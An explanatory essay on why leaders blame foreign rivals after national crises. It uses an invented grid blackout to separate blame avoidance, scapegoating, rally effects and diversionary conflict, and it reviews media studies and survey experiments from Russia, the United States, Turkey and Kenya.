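# Why Leaders Blame Foreign Rivals After National Crises, and What This Means for an AI Disaster

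## What it means to blame a foreign rival for a crisis

After a national crisis, a leader has to explain what caused it, often before anyone knows, and one option is to blame a foreign rival. Political scientists and psychologists have studied that choice under several terms, including blame avoidance, scapegoating, the rally effect and diversionary conflict. Commentators often use these terms interchangeably, although they mean different things. The choice matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system could contribute to a disaster whose cause remains uncertain for weeks, with malfunction, misuse and foreign attack all still plausible.

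An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose that one evening in January the power grid fails across half of a country. Engineers cannot yet tell whether a faulty software update, worn-out equipment or an intruder brought it down. An election is four months away. Across the strait lies a hostile state whose hackers have probed the grid before. The leader could do any of the following:

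- announce that nobody knows the cause yet, and tell people where to find heated shelters
- say that power will return by morning and that the harm is smaller than it looks on television
- say that the private company running the grid ignored warnings
- say that the hostile state attacked the grid
- blame the hostile state for the attack and also for ten years of neglected power lines
- give the hostile state until Friday to hand over the hackers or lose access to the country's ports
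- revive an old fishing dispute with the hostile state, send patrol boats, and say nothing about the blackout
- seize two of the hostile state's cargo ships and call this the answer to the attack on the grid

### The two parts of blame

The political scientist Christopher Hood breaks blame into two perceptions, both of which are necessary. People must think that someone could have avoided the harm (perceived avoidable harm) and that a particular person or organization caused it, by acting or by failing to act (perceived responsibility). After an earthquake, for example, many people will blame a minister for a badly built school that collapsed, but few will blame one for the earthquake itself.

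Because both parts are perceptions, a leader can escape blame for a harm they caused and be blamed for one they could not have prevented. For the same reason, an excuse can target either part. A leader who says "Power will be back by morning" is playing down the harm. One who says "No grid could have survived that cold" admits the harm but denies that anyone could have avoided it. One who says "The company ignored warnings" admits that the harm was avoidable but blames the company for it.

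Politicians tend to use such defenses in a certain order, which Hood and colleagues named the "staged retreat." According to the book chapter *Confront or concede*, politicians first deny that the problem is severe, then that they are responsible for it, then that they deserve punishment, and they move to the next defense only when one fails. Researchers found this pattern in majoritarian systems, where the winning side governs alone. The chapter argues that countries with a tradition of power-sharing may expect and accept different behavior, so the order may not hold there.

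An accusation against a foreign state fits awkwardly into that retreat because it depends on the harm being large. A leader who has called the blackout trivial will have trouble later calling it an act of aggression. The accusation also does not remove all responsibility at home. If the hackers got in because a ministry had put off a security upgrade, voters can hold the hostile state responsible for the attack and the leader responsible for the weak defenses.

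### Separating the terms

Blame avoidance is the broadest of the terms. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) define it as "all kinds of integrity-protecting activities by officeholders" who face events that could attract blame. It can start before any harm occurs, as when a minister hands a risky decision to an independent agency. The political scientist Kent Weaver drew up a well-known list of blame-avoidance strategies.

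Externalizing blame means avoiding blame by assigning responsibility to an actor outside the country. *Autocratic blame games*, by the political scientist Scott Williamson, gives the example of Russia, where state-controlled media credit Vladimir Putin and his government for good economic news and blame foreign actors or the global economy for domestic problems. Only blaming the foreign actors fits the definition, because the global economy is not an actor. A statement can externalize blame whether or not it is true.

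*A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, 2012) defines scapegoating as attributing "inordinate blame for a negative outcome" to a person or group. The target can be at home or abroad, and may be partly at fault. A company that caused a tenth of the damage but takes all of the blame is a scapegoat. One of the paper's examples is politicians who blamed China for the worldwide recession. Rothschild and colleagues argue that people scapegoat for two separate reasons: to feel less guilty about a harm they helped to cause, and to regain a sense of control when a harm seems to have no explanation.

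*The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray 2017) describes the rally effect in the United States as a surge, usually short-lived, in public approval of the president during an international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller, who first specified the idea in 1970, limited it to events that are international, that directly involve the country and its president, and that are specific, dramatic and sharply focused. A blackout of unknown cause is dramatic and sharply focused, but it is not international. Accusing a foreign state adds the international element and turns a domestic failure into the sort of event that might produce a rally, though Murray reports that most rallies are small.

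In a diversionary conflict, a leader starts or escalates a foreign dispute to ease political trouble at home, perhaps hoping for a rally in public support. This differs from externalizing blame mainly because the dispute can have nothing to do with the original trouble. A leader facing anger over a power grid failure could start a dispute over fishing without mentioning the grid. Diversionary conflict is the hardest of these terms to apply because it depends on the leader's purpose, and outsiders can observe only conduct. Murray notes that scholars looking for diversionary behavior by leaders have had inconsistent and inconclusive results.

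An audience cost is a penalty that comes from the public. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) defines it as the domestic penalty a leader would suffer for "making foreign threats and then backing down". Backing out of a commitment can bring the same penalty. A bare accusation contains neither a threat nor a commitment, so withdrawing it does not strictly bring an audience cost, although it may well embarrass the accuser. The accuser also faces refutation risk, which is the chance that someone publicly shows the accusation to be wrong while the accuser can still be punished for it. Refutation risk arises only where the evidence could turn against the charge, whereas a leader can incur an audience cost for dropping a threat even against a guilty state.

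With these definitions, the leader's options sort as follows.

| What the leader does | Term that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Says the cause is unknown and directs people to shelters | None | Assigns responsibility to nobody and plays nothing down |
| Calls the harm small | Blame avoidance | Disputes the harm |
| Accuses the grid company | Blame avoidance | Moves responsibility but keeps it inside the country; also scapegoating if the company's part was minor |
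| Accuses the hostile state of an attack | Externalizing blame | Moves responsibility abroad, whether or not the charge is true |
| Adds ten years of neglected power lines to the charge | Externalizing blame and scapegoating | The hostile state had no part in the neglect |
| Sets a Friday deadline | Externalizing blame, with exposure to an audience cost | Couples the accusation with a threat that the leader may have to drop |
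| Revives the fishing dispute | Diversionary conflict, if the purpose is domestic | Escalates abroad without explaining the blackout |
| Seizes cargo ships as an answer to the attack | Externalizing blame, and diversionary conflict if the purpose is domestic | Assigns the cause and escalates |

Writers confuse the terms because a single act can fit both. By seizing the cargo ships, the leader both blames the hostile state for breaking the grid and starts a new dispute. Even if the blame is well founded, the dispute could still help the election campaign. The seizure could also be an ordinary reprisal that the leader would have ordered in any year.

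Only the announcement about shelters fits none of the terms, and such statements are less common than they seem. Hood counts even a quick apology as a way for officeholders to deflate blame, since an early admission can end a story that a long denial would have kept alive.

### Guilt, belief and gain

Arguments about such accusations usually fail to separate three questions: whether the hostile state did it, whether the leader believes it did, and whether the leader gains by saying so. The answers can come in any combination. A leader can gain from an accusation that is true and sincerely believed, sincerely believe a false one, or make one without believing it and turn out to be right. Calling an accusation a lie is a claim about what the leader believes. Showing that the leader stood to gain does not establish that claim, and it establishes even less about who caused the crisis.

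What the leader's gain does affect is how much a listener should learn from hearing the accusation. Some invented numbers make this exact. Say that a listener begins by giving a 30 percent chance to the hostile state's guilt. One leader has nothing to gain, and would make the accusation in 90 percent of the cases where the state was guilty and 10 percent of those where it was innocent. By Bayes' rule, hearing this leader accuse should raise the listener's estimate to

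(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79 percent.

Another leader has a strong motive to blame a foreign rival, and would accuse it in 90 percent of the cases where it is guilty and 80 percent of the cases where it is innocent. This leader's accusation raises the estimate only from 30 to about 33 percent. A strong motive makes an accusation nearly uninformative, but the accusation is never evidence of innocence as long as the leader is at least as likely to accuse a guilty state as an innocent one. The listener has to rely on other evidence, such as the grid's logs.

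Whether leaders believe an accusation and whether they gain from it are also not fully separate questions. The psychologist Alicke (2000) describes "blame validation," in which people review evidence in a way that favors blaming whoever arouses their most negative feelings or behaves as badly as they expected. A leader and advisers who dislike a hostile state may read an ambiguous log file as proof of its guilt without anyone lying, because their motive for the accusation has shaped their belief in it.

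Critics most often cite timing as evidence of a motive, but timing alone is weak evidence. The American think tank FPRI (2017) describes the summer of 1998, when Bill Clinton admitted on television to a relationship with a White House intern, Monica Lewinsky. Three days later, his administration announced airstrikes on suspected terrorist sites in Sudan and Afghanistan. Many observers called it a diversionary war, and a journalist asked the Secretary of Defense whether he had seen *Wag the Dog*, a film from the year before in which the White House invents a war to distract from a sex scandal. But the strikes also came thirteen days after the bombing of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, so their timing is also consistent with an ordinary reprisal. Al-Qaeda was responsible for the bombings, whatever Clinton's reasons for acting that week.

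An observer can learn more by comparing how confident a leader sounded on a given day with what investigators had told the leader by then. A leader who says "there is no doubt" while engineers are still considering three explanations is claiming more certainty than their findings support. This is true even if investigators later confirm the accusation, because the leader could not have known that they would. It also helps to ask whether the leader would have accused a friendly state on the same evidence.

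Private doubts are the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because they bear directly on what the leader believed, but they are usually the last to come to light. Minutes, cables or testimony may show that a leader who sounded certain in public was unsure in private. The absence of such records proves less, since a leader influenced by blame validation would have no doubts to write down. None of this evidence can settle who caused the blackout, because a leader who had doubts may still have accused the right country.

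### Why the target is a rival, and why unclear causes matter

Only some foreign countries count as rivals. *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics*, by Thompson, Sakuwa and Hosur Suhas, uses the term strategic rivalry only for pairs of states in which each regards the other as a dangerous competitor and treats it as an enemy. Echevarria's *Strategic Rivalries* (2026) gives a fuller test, taken from earlier work by Thompson. Rivals see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, they are in the same competitive league, and they have recurring disputes that could become military. The United States and China meet the test, as do India and China, and Israel and Iran.

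Echevarria, who teaches at the US Army War College, later defined a threat as capability plus intention, and a rival as a threat with a history of hostile behavior, in *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (2026). He calls rivals the "usual suspects", a phrase from the film *Casablanca*. He notes that the film's police captain used it to misdirect his men, since he knew who the culprit was, but Echevarria means it literally. A leader who blames a rival after a crisis may sincerely suspect it because of its history, or may be diverting attention from a culprit the leader already knows.

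His sum closely matches what psychologists say about scapegoats. Rothschild and colleagues use the psychologist Peter Glick's idea of a "viable" scapegoat, one that people see as having both the ability and the malicious intent to have caused the harm. Unlike a weak or friendly country, a rival has both, along with a record that the public already knows. This makes the charge hard to judge, because the qualities that make a rival a convenient scapegoat also make it a reasonable suspect.

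The history of rivalry gives some ground for suspicion, though less than it might appear to. Echevarria cites figures in which rivals account for 77.3 percent of wars between 1816 and 1999, and for 91.3 percent of those after 1945. These figures show whom a state is likely to be fighting if it is at war. They don't measure how often rivals cause blackouts, most of which involve no foreign state.

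All this matters most when the cause is unclear. If engineers find within an hour that a transformer exploded, a leader who blames the rival will soon look foolish. If they find a foreign intruder's code and publish it, the evidence largely explains the accusation, whatever the leader's motives. In other cases, the evidence does not settle the cause for some time, and people promote competing explanations. *Avoiding blame in policy crises in different institutional settings* (De Ruiter and Kuipers, 2022) calls this a "framing contest", in which officeholders, opponents, the media and the public compete to explain the cause and assign responsibility. According to the paper, the contest more often than not turns into a blame game for the officeholder in power.

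The public may also be readier to accept a culprit during that period. In an experiment by Rothschild and colleagues, some participants read that environmental destruction had unknown causes, and others read that people like themselves had caused it. Both groups then blamed oil companies more than participants who had read neither message. Reading that the causes were unknown had this effect because it weakened participants' sense of personal control. The experiment differs from a leader accusing a foreign state, since the participants were private individuals and the target was an industry with an obvious connection to the harm. Still, it suggests that uncertainty increases the demand for someone to blame when there is the least evidence about who is responsible. In the January blackout, the election is four months away, but the engineers might need six months to find the cause.

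## Why leaders gain from moving blame abroad

A leader who blames a foreign state risks retaliation from abroad, which a leader who blames the grid company does not. The argument that foreign blame pays anyway has five premises:

- Voters punish losses more than they reward gains.
- They punish a leader mostly for losses that they trace to that leader.
- A foreign culprit makes a loss harder to trace to the leader.
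- A rival is a cheap culprit, because it has no vote, the public already dislikes it and few people believe its denials.
- The costs of the accusation come later, and other people pay part of them.

All five can be true whether or not the foreign state is guilty.

### From a loss to a foreign culprit

Much of the research on blame avoidance builds on Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). The paper argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver adds that people also pay more attention to negative information than to positive. The leader in the January blackout could therefore lose more votes over one night without power than they had won from ten winters of reliable supply.

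How much support a leader loses after a blackout depends on whether voters connect it with the leader. Williamson writes that leaders attract more blame when the public can clearly see their influence over the decisions that caused a grievance. Political scientists call this clarity of responsibility. Before the leader accuses anyone, voters can trace the blackout from the grid company to the regulator, then to the minister and the leader. Blaming a foreign attack gives voters another culprit, one who meant to do harm. Even voters who blame the leader for weak defenses will probably blame the attacker more.

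The hostile state cannot easily defend itself. Voters who dislike it are prone to what Alicke calls blame validation, so they will tend to read unclear evidence as proof of its guilt. Its denial is weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty state would also deny the attack. To clear itself, it might have to open its hackers' files to foreign investigators, and it would probably refuse even if it were innocent.

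The least secure premise is that voters won't feel the harm from blaming a hostile state until after the election. That state could retaliate within days, well before the vote. If it responds with tariffs, though, exporters will suffer first, and shoppers may not notice higher prices until after the election.

Blaming a foreign rival also limits what a leader can do later. Weaver points out that American politicians cannot agree to a tax increase after attacking their opponents over taxes without looking like hypocrites. Some welcome this constraint, hoping it will force the other party to compromise. A leader who has called a hostile state an aggressor will have similar trouble signing a fishing agreement with it.

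### Where foreign blame fits among the strategies

The strategies in Weaver's 1986 article include:

- agenda limitation, which means keeping an awkward issue out of public debate
- scapegoating
- passing the buck, which means leaving a decision to someone else
- jumping on the bandwagon, which means defecting to the popular side

Weaver's 2013 paper also describes "circling the wagons", in which the leaders of opposing parties strike a deal in private and defend it together.

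Blaming a foreign state comes closest to scapegoating, though by the psychologists' definition it counts only if the state receives more blame than it deserves. It can also limit the agenda, since time spent on questions about hackers leaves less time for questions about power lines. And it may push the opposition to circle the wagons, because disputing the accusation can look like siding with the enemy. Passing the buck fits poorly, because leaders don't give a hostile state responsibility for running the grid.

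Christopher Hood sorts strategies for avoiding blame by what the officeholder tries to change. Presentational strategies try to change what the public thinks, through spin, excuses and arguments. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example by delegating a task. Policy strategies change rules and procedures so that officeholders have less discretion, and therefore fewer choices to answer for.

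Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) note in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* that agency and policy strategies deflect blame only if they are in place before the trouble starts. Once media coverage is intense, officeholders must rely largely on presentation. This helps to explain the appeal of accusing a foreign rival, a presentational strategy that needs no new law, budget or organization. The leader can make the accusation on the night of the blackout. Accepting blame is also a presentational strategy, and Miller and Reeves (2022) compare the two in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*.

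Agency and policy strategies can still protect a leader who accuses a foreign state. An intelligence agency that announces the culprit will share the embarrassment if it is wrong. If an existing law imposes sanctions on any state the agency names, the leader can tell angry exporters that the law left no choice. Weaver calls similar arrangements in pensions and budgets "government by autopilot", and warns that the politicians who set them up can also end them.

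Leaders' reasons for delegating are also hard to determine, as Boerbaitz notes in a review of Hood's book *The Blame Game*. A leader who leaves an announcement to an intelligence agency may want to avoid blame for it, or may think that experts should make it.

### Why the public may want a culprit

Research on scapegoating suggests that many voters want someone to blame even without a leader's persuasion. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people rid themselves of guilt and feelings of inferiority by seeing a target group as immoral or dangerous, even in matters unrelated to those feelings. Rothschild and colleagues report that this broad theory found little empirical support. Their own theory of guilt and control covers only blame for a particular harm.

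Their first experiment, about oil companies, had 114 participants on a university campus in the American Midwest. To induce guilt, the researchers asked one group how often they did things that harm the environment, such as driving when they could walk. A second group read about unknown causes, and a comparison group answered harmless questions about daily life. On a six-point scale, blame for oil companies averaged 4.53 in the guilt group, 4.66 in the unknown-causes group and 3.94 in the comparison group.

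These differences are modest, and a reminder of environmental harm might have produced some of them, because the comparison group had read nothing about it. To address this, the second experiment gave everyone the same information about climate change and varied only the stated cause. Before assigning blame, participants did a writing task that let them affirm either their moral worth or their control over some other part of life. Affirming moral worth weakened the blame that came from guilt, and affirming control weakened the blame that came from uncertainty.

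In the third experiment, participants could blame climate change on either oil companies or the Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology. Only blaming the oil companies, which could plausibly have caused the harm, relieved guilt or restored a sense of control. Participants who felt guilty and could blame the oil companies also became less willing to change their own harmful behavior. If the same holds for nations, a plausible foreign culprit could weaken the public's demand for repairs to its own country's power lines.

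A powerful enemy can be comforting. People can watch and resist a single enemy, but they can do little about random danger. Rothschild and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people reminded of scattered dangers, such as natural disasters and airborne diseases, held a personal enemy more responsible for unrelated misfortunes such as lost computer files. In a follow-up, people who had thought about such dangers felt more in control of their lives if they then read about an enemy capable of many kinds of harm.

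Most people who lost power in the January blackout would have no reason to feel guilty about it, so their motive is more likely the wish for control. Guilt could matter more for officials who postponed repairs.

### How Russian television assigned blame

The best measurement of this pattern over many years comes from Russia. In the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018), the political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal describe their study of 305,061 news reports from January 1999 to July 2016 by Channel 1, the country's largest state-controlled television channel. They first checked whether the channel hid bad economic news. If it did, it should have mentioned the stock market less often on days of steep falls than on days of steep rises, but it covered both about equally. The channel generally reported when an economic indicator was doing badly.

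They then studied how the channel explained the news. They found 13,173 fragments that mainly concerned Russia's domestic economy and had 544 Russian-speaking coders, recruited online, assess a random sample of 6,706. The coders judged whether each fragment was good or bad news for the Russian economy and whether the report attributed that news to Vladimir Putin, other Russian officials, foreign governments, or the foreign economy and foreign businesses.

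The channel credited Putin with about a quarter of the good news and blamed him for almost none of the bad. It attributed a larger share of the bad news than of the good to foreign powers. Rozenas and Stukal call this selective attribution. The pattern does not mean that any single report was false, since foreign events do affect Russia's economy. But Putin was president or prime minister for nearly the whole period, so it is hard to believe that he caused almost none of the problems.

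In an interview for Stats and Stories' *How Autocrats Use Statistics*, Rozenas said that state media did censor news of protests and official corruption. He suggested that they left the economic figures alone because viewers could check them against their own lives. Someone in a distant province may not know about a protest in St. Petersburg, but they know groceries cost more. A blackout is even harder to hide than inflation, so a leader has more to gain from disputing its cause than from denying it happened.

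A second study, *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Field, Kliger and colleagues, 2018), found more coverage of a rival after bad economic news, which is not quite the same as blame. It analyzed more than 100,000 articles from 2003 to 2016 in *Izvestia*, a newspaper under strong government influence. When the Russian stock market fell by 10 percent, mentions of the United States typically rose by about 3.5 percent the next month. Changes in coverage did not predict changes in the market. The articles emphasized American moral failings and threats to the United States.

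Field and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of distraction. The timing fits, but other events could explain part of the pattern. The American sanctions of 2014, for example, both hurt the Russian market and gave newspapers a reason to write about the United States.

### Other targets closer to home

A foreign rival is only one of the possible targets, and each has its own drawbacks for the leader.

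| Target | How it can hit back | How well it can answer the charge | Main risk to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition party | Wins votes | Well, through its own politicians and supporters | The charge looks partisan, or absurd if the party has been out of power for years |
| Government agency | Leaks documents, testifies | Well, because it holds the files | The leader oversees it |
| Private company | Sues, cuts jobs, funds opponents | Well, with records and lawyers | People ask why the government did not regulate it |
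| Ethnic or religious minority | Protests, but has few votes | Badly | Violence against innocent people |
| International body | Withholds help | Fairly well, though often cautiously | The government may have voted for the decision it now attacks |
| Foreign rival | Retaliates | Badly, because the public distrusts it | The dispute escalates, or people ask why defenses failed |

Blaming a government agency may protect a leader less than it seems to. Hood and colleagues studied a 2002 scandal over the grading of England's school-leaving exams, and they question the common belief that delegating work to an agency shields ministers when it goes wrong. The chair of the exams authority left on September 27, but the education secretary, Estelle Morris, still resigned on October 24. One difficulty with blaming an agency is that a domestic inquiry can demand its files, which may show what the minister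 knew, whereas it has no such power over a foreign state.

Minorities are the domestic group least able to answer back. In *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues studied how Americans reacted to different explanations for the suffering of working-class Americans. Telling participants that their own group was responsible could increase their outrage at illegal immigrants when these immigrants were available as a scapegoat. An accusation against a rival state may also turn the public against people at home who have family ties to it.

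The type of harm also limits whom a leader can believably blame. A rival with skilled hackers is a plausible culprit for a blackout but would be hard to blame for a flood.

### Does an accusation admit a failure to protect?

A leader who says that a foreign state attacked the grid also implies that the government failed to stop it. This is a serious drawback, because protecting the country is one of a leader's most basic duties. But leaders can seldom escape blame altogether, so they usually have to choose between options that all hurt them. *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* describes incumbents caught in a policy controversy as having a lot to lose and little to win.

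Whether a leader gains by blaming a foreign attack depends on what the leader would otherwise have to admit. If power lines failed because the leader had cut the maintenance budget, an attack is the better explanation. The leader can say that the attacker chose the time and place, and can promise to hit back, whereas a leader who admits neglect can only promise to pay for repairs. If the lines failed on the coldest night in a century, the weather is the better excuse, because accusing a rival would only raise new questions about national defense. The accusation is most dangerous when intelligence agencies had warned the leader of an attack, since it gives journalists a reason to look for those warnings.

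The objection therefore shows when leaders will find foreign blame unattractive, but not that it never benefits them. It also gives an accuser a reason to call the attack sophisticated, whether or not it was, because voters will more easily forgive a government for losing to a highly skilled enemy than for leaving a password unchanged.

### Democracies and autocracies

Autocrats have less to fear from elections, but public anger can still bring them down. Williamson argues that the more they dominate decisions, the more exposed they are to blame. In Egypt's 2011 uprising, many protesters blamed President Hosni Mubarak directly and demanded his removal. Jordan's king is also dominant, but he shares power with ministers and members of parliament, who take much of the blame. People also expect less of a monarch, who inherits the job, than of a president who claims to govern on the people's behalf.

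Even a dominant ruler can blame subordinates. Russia's Channel 1 also attributed a good deal of bad news to officials below Putin, according to Rozenas, although it credited them with more good news than bad. This evidence only partly supports the idea that a ruler who has taken over every institution has few believable culprits left at home and more reason to look abroad.

Leaders who control the media can spread foreign blame more easily. In a theoretical model by Guriev and Treisman, a ruler can use propaganda to blame economic failures on external conditions. *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* (Rosenfeld 2018) distinguishes two ways media control might help a leader. Voters may not notice that the economy has worsened, or they may notice and blame someone else. Rosenfeld's results suggest that this advantage has limits.

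Leaders in democracies face journalists and opponents who can challenge an accusation, but they also have more people to blame at home. Weaver argues that in the United States, attacks on the other party rouse the core supporters who supply money, campaign work and votes. If both parties dislike a foreign rival, blaming it is less useful for rousing those supporters, but the accusation is also harder for the opposition to attack.

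Nobody has yet shown that autocrats blame foreigners more often than democratic leaders do. Rozenas and Stukal studied one channel in one country, and they call for comparative studies using the same measures elsewhere.

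## Whether blaming others works: the experiments

The argument for blaming a foreign rival assumes that voters will believe the rival is at fault and judge the leader less harshly. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption in survey experiments, which compare the answers of people randomly assigned to read different texts. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups most likely comes from the texts.

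In the experiments, leaders who shifted blame mostly gained little support, and some lost it. But the experiments that measured support for a leader rarely presented a hostile state as the culprit, and the experiments that did present one mostly measured whether people wanted to retaliate.

### Blame that came back to the leader

In *When blame avoidance backfires*, Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues (2022) tested the term "Chinese virus", which President Donald Trump began using for COVID-19 in March 2020. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for paid tasks between June 25 and 27, 2020, when the United States had reported more than 120,000 deaths, and kept 1,439 usable responses.

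Four groups read about testing for the virus under the Trump administration. Each group's text called the disease either "Chinese virus" or "COVID-19". It also gave either the share of people seeking a test who could get one (65 percent, for example) or the share who could not (35 percent), which is equivalent but sounds worse. A fifth group, the baseline, read only that the administration faced the challenge of testing people for a new virus. Everyone then wrote who in the United States had done a bad job of responding to the pandemic, and why. The researchers used software to sort these answers by topic.

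Participants who read "Chinese virus" wrote more about Trump's failings than those who read "COVID-19", and less about the failings of state governments and the public. Conservatives also blamed Trump more after reading the label. China did not appear in any of the main topics of their responses. Trump had said he wanted to draw attention to China's responsibility, but when participants could pick culprits from a list, the label did not raise blame of the Chinese government. It very slightly raised blame of Chinese people living in the United States, who had nothing to do with the outbreak.

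The favorable testing figures worked slightly better. Conservatives who read them blamed Trump less. Participants overall criticized his testing program slightly less but criticized him more in general.

Porumbescu and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a sign of incompetence. A simpler possibility is that reading it just brought Trump to mind, because Americans had by then heard the phrase for three months, often from him. That would produce more answers about Trump without changing anyone's opinion of him. People would not already associate a new accusation with a particular leader.

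The experiment also made it hard for China to attract blame. The question was who had done a bad job in the United States, and the label names a place of origin without accusing anyone there of wrongdoing. The experiment also measured what people chose to write about, not how they would vote. It is therefore good evidence that a familiar slogan failed, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a specific charge against a foreign government.

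An experiment in Turkey measured support for the leader directly. In February 2023, three months before an election, two earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there. That spring, researchers showed 3,839 adults a news article about the destruction. Some versions added that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan blamed fate, the political opposition or private construction companies, and he had in fact blamed all three. Another version said, falsely, that he had fired a minister.

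Among people who read only about the destruction, Erdoğan's approval was 43 percent. It was 35 percent among those who read that he blamed fate and 37 percent among those who read that he blamed the opposition. Blaming the construction companies or the minister made no clear difference. In later discussion groups, Erdoğan's supporters and opponents both objected to politicians who used the disaster to win votes.

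The two drops in approval appeared only when the researchers first asked participants whether they agreed with the excuse. Participants who rated Erdoğan right after reading the excuse showed no clear change. An excuse may therefore hurt a leader most when people stop to judge it, and journalists and opposition parties will usually make sure they do.

Accepting blame may work better than shifting it. Miller and Reeves compared the two in experiments on invented and real crises, and found that elected executives kept more public support when they accepted responsibility, and that people thought better of their leadership. This finding applies only partly to the January blackout. A leader can accept responsibility for neglected power lines, but if hackers broke the grid, claiming full responsibility would be false.

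### Blame that stuck but barely helped

Governments that borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, often blame it for the tax increases and spending cuts that follow. Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, tested whether blaming the IMF protects the government. Around New Year 2024, they recruited 1,946 Kenyans through Facebook advertisements and showed each of them one of three invented newspaper articles about higher taxes and lower fuel subsidies. In the first, the government announced the measures. In the second, the IMF demanded them and the government had little choice. The third also described the IMF's demands but added that the opposition blamed President William Ruto.

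The article about the IMF's demands raised support for Ruto by 7 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If support follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the public to about the 53rd percentile. Among readers who recalled the headline, the estimated gain was 10 percent of a standard deviation. When the opposition responded, the gain shrank by almost half, and what remained could be due to chance. With effects this small, the difference between the two articles might also be due to chance.

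People who read about the IMF's demands blamed the IMF a good deal more, by 30 to 40 percent of a standard deviation. But when they rated Ruto's responsibility separately, on a scale from 0 to 10, they blamed him as much as people who had not read about the demands. Reading about the demands helped him only when the researchers asked who was *most* responsible. The share naming him was then 12 percentage points lower, or an estimated 20 points lower among attentive readers.

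Voters can blame someone else more without blaming their leader less. If a leader commissions a poll asking "Who is most to blame for the blackout?", the hostile state may rise to the top of the list. The leader may then conclude that the accusation is working, even though voters hold the leader just as responsible as before.

Some features of the experiment made blaming the IMF more likely to work for Ruto. He had seldom blamed it in public, so the message was fairly new, and it came in a newspaper headline, where it may have looked less self-serving than in a speech. But other features worked against him. Participants read only one article, while a real campaign can last for months. Ruto had also come to support the measures, so he had trouble posing as an opponent of them. And the IMF is a poor stand-in for an enemy because it is a lender that governments invite in.

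Erdoğan's response to Turkey's 2018 currency crisis is closer to blaming a foreign rival. He blamed foreign powers and the central bank, although his own government's policies had helped cause the crisis, as Wyer recounts in *For Turkey’s Erdogan, Changing the Subject Is More Effective*. *Effectiveness of Incumbent’s Strategic Communication during Economic Crisis under Electoral Authoritarianism* (Aytaç 2021) tested such messages in a survey experiment. Shifting blame neither hurt Erdoğan nor raised approval of his economic policies. Talking about something other than the economy worked better for him.

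### When the suspect is a hostile state

Experiments on cyberattacks name particular states as suspects and vary how certain it is that they were responsible. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans how the United States should respond to a series of hypothetical attacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which investigators might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible, or 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom was.

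The less certain the investigators were, the less people supported economic, diplomatic or military retaliation. But doubt reduced support less when the suspect was a rival than when it was an ally. This supports the idea that rivals are easier to blame, because a leader who accuses one can win support for retaliation with weaker evidence. It also means that the public demands the least evidence in the cases where a mistake could start a war.

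How people respond to an accusation also depends on who endorses it. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) examined how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack. Democrats and Republicans differed on how much of a threat Russia posed in cyberspace, but reacted similarly to experts' assessments of a claim. Both trusted independent experts far more than U.S. intelligence agencies. Democrats were less willing to support retaliation when Trump, then president, had proposed it. Leal and Musgrave call this cheerleading, meaning that people give the answer that helps their side, whatever they believe about the attack.

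This is a problem for the leader in the January blackout, because an intelligence agency can accuse a rival within days but persuades people less than outside experts do, and those experts may need months and access to the grid's logs.

A denial from the accused state can also have some effect, even if few people believe it. In another set of experiments, Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. All of them saw evidence of the country's guilt, but those who read that it denied the attack were less eager to escalate than those who read that it claimed responsibility.

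An accusation may do less harm to a leader's image as a protector than one might expect. *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (2024) reports a three-country experiment in which cyberattacks did not lower people's trust in their government's ability to protect them. In the United States they raised it, apparently by making people angry. Anger may also make people surer of who did it. Researchers who studied reactions to unclaimed terrorist attacks argue that the attacked public tends to be angrier than outsiders, and that anger makes people feel certain and want someone to blame.

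None of this shows that accusing a hostile state protects a leader from blame. The Kenyan results suggest that many voters who believed the accusation would still blame the government for weak defenses.

### What could reconcile the results

People who dislike a country seem more likely to believe accusations against it, but no more likely to forgive the accuser. This would explain why Americans gave rivals less benefit of the doubt over cyberattacks, while a label that pointed at China did not help Trump. Someone can believe that a virus came from China and still think the American government handled it badly.

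Whether the blame is plausible probably matters more than whether voters dislike the party being blamed. Construction companies in Turkey had built many of the buildings that collapsed, and Erdoğan lost nothing by blaming them. Fate was a worse excuse in a country where everyone knows that earthquakes happen. But a false or exaggerated charge can also be plausible, and voters have little means of checking a claim about a hacker's code.

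Excuses can do less when responsibility is clear. Kenyans knew that Ruto's government was raising their taxes, and Americans knew that the federal government was struggling to provide tests. In both cases, people knew what the harm was and disagreed only about who should answer for it. In the January blackout, nobody yet knows what happened, so a leader who names a foreign attacker offers the first explanation instead of competing with one voters can already see. These experiments may therefore understate how well foreign blame works while a cause remains unknown. They also give no reason to think that the benefit would last if engineers then reported that a software update was to blame.

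Partisanship explains only part of these results. In the baseline group of the "Chinese virus" experiment, conservatives already blamed Trump less than other people did, but party loyalty did not make conservatives welcome the label. Ruto's voters and opponents responded similarly to the article about the IMF, and party loyalty did not consistently change how Turks reacted to Erdoğan's excuses.

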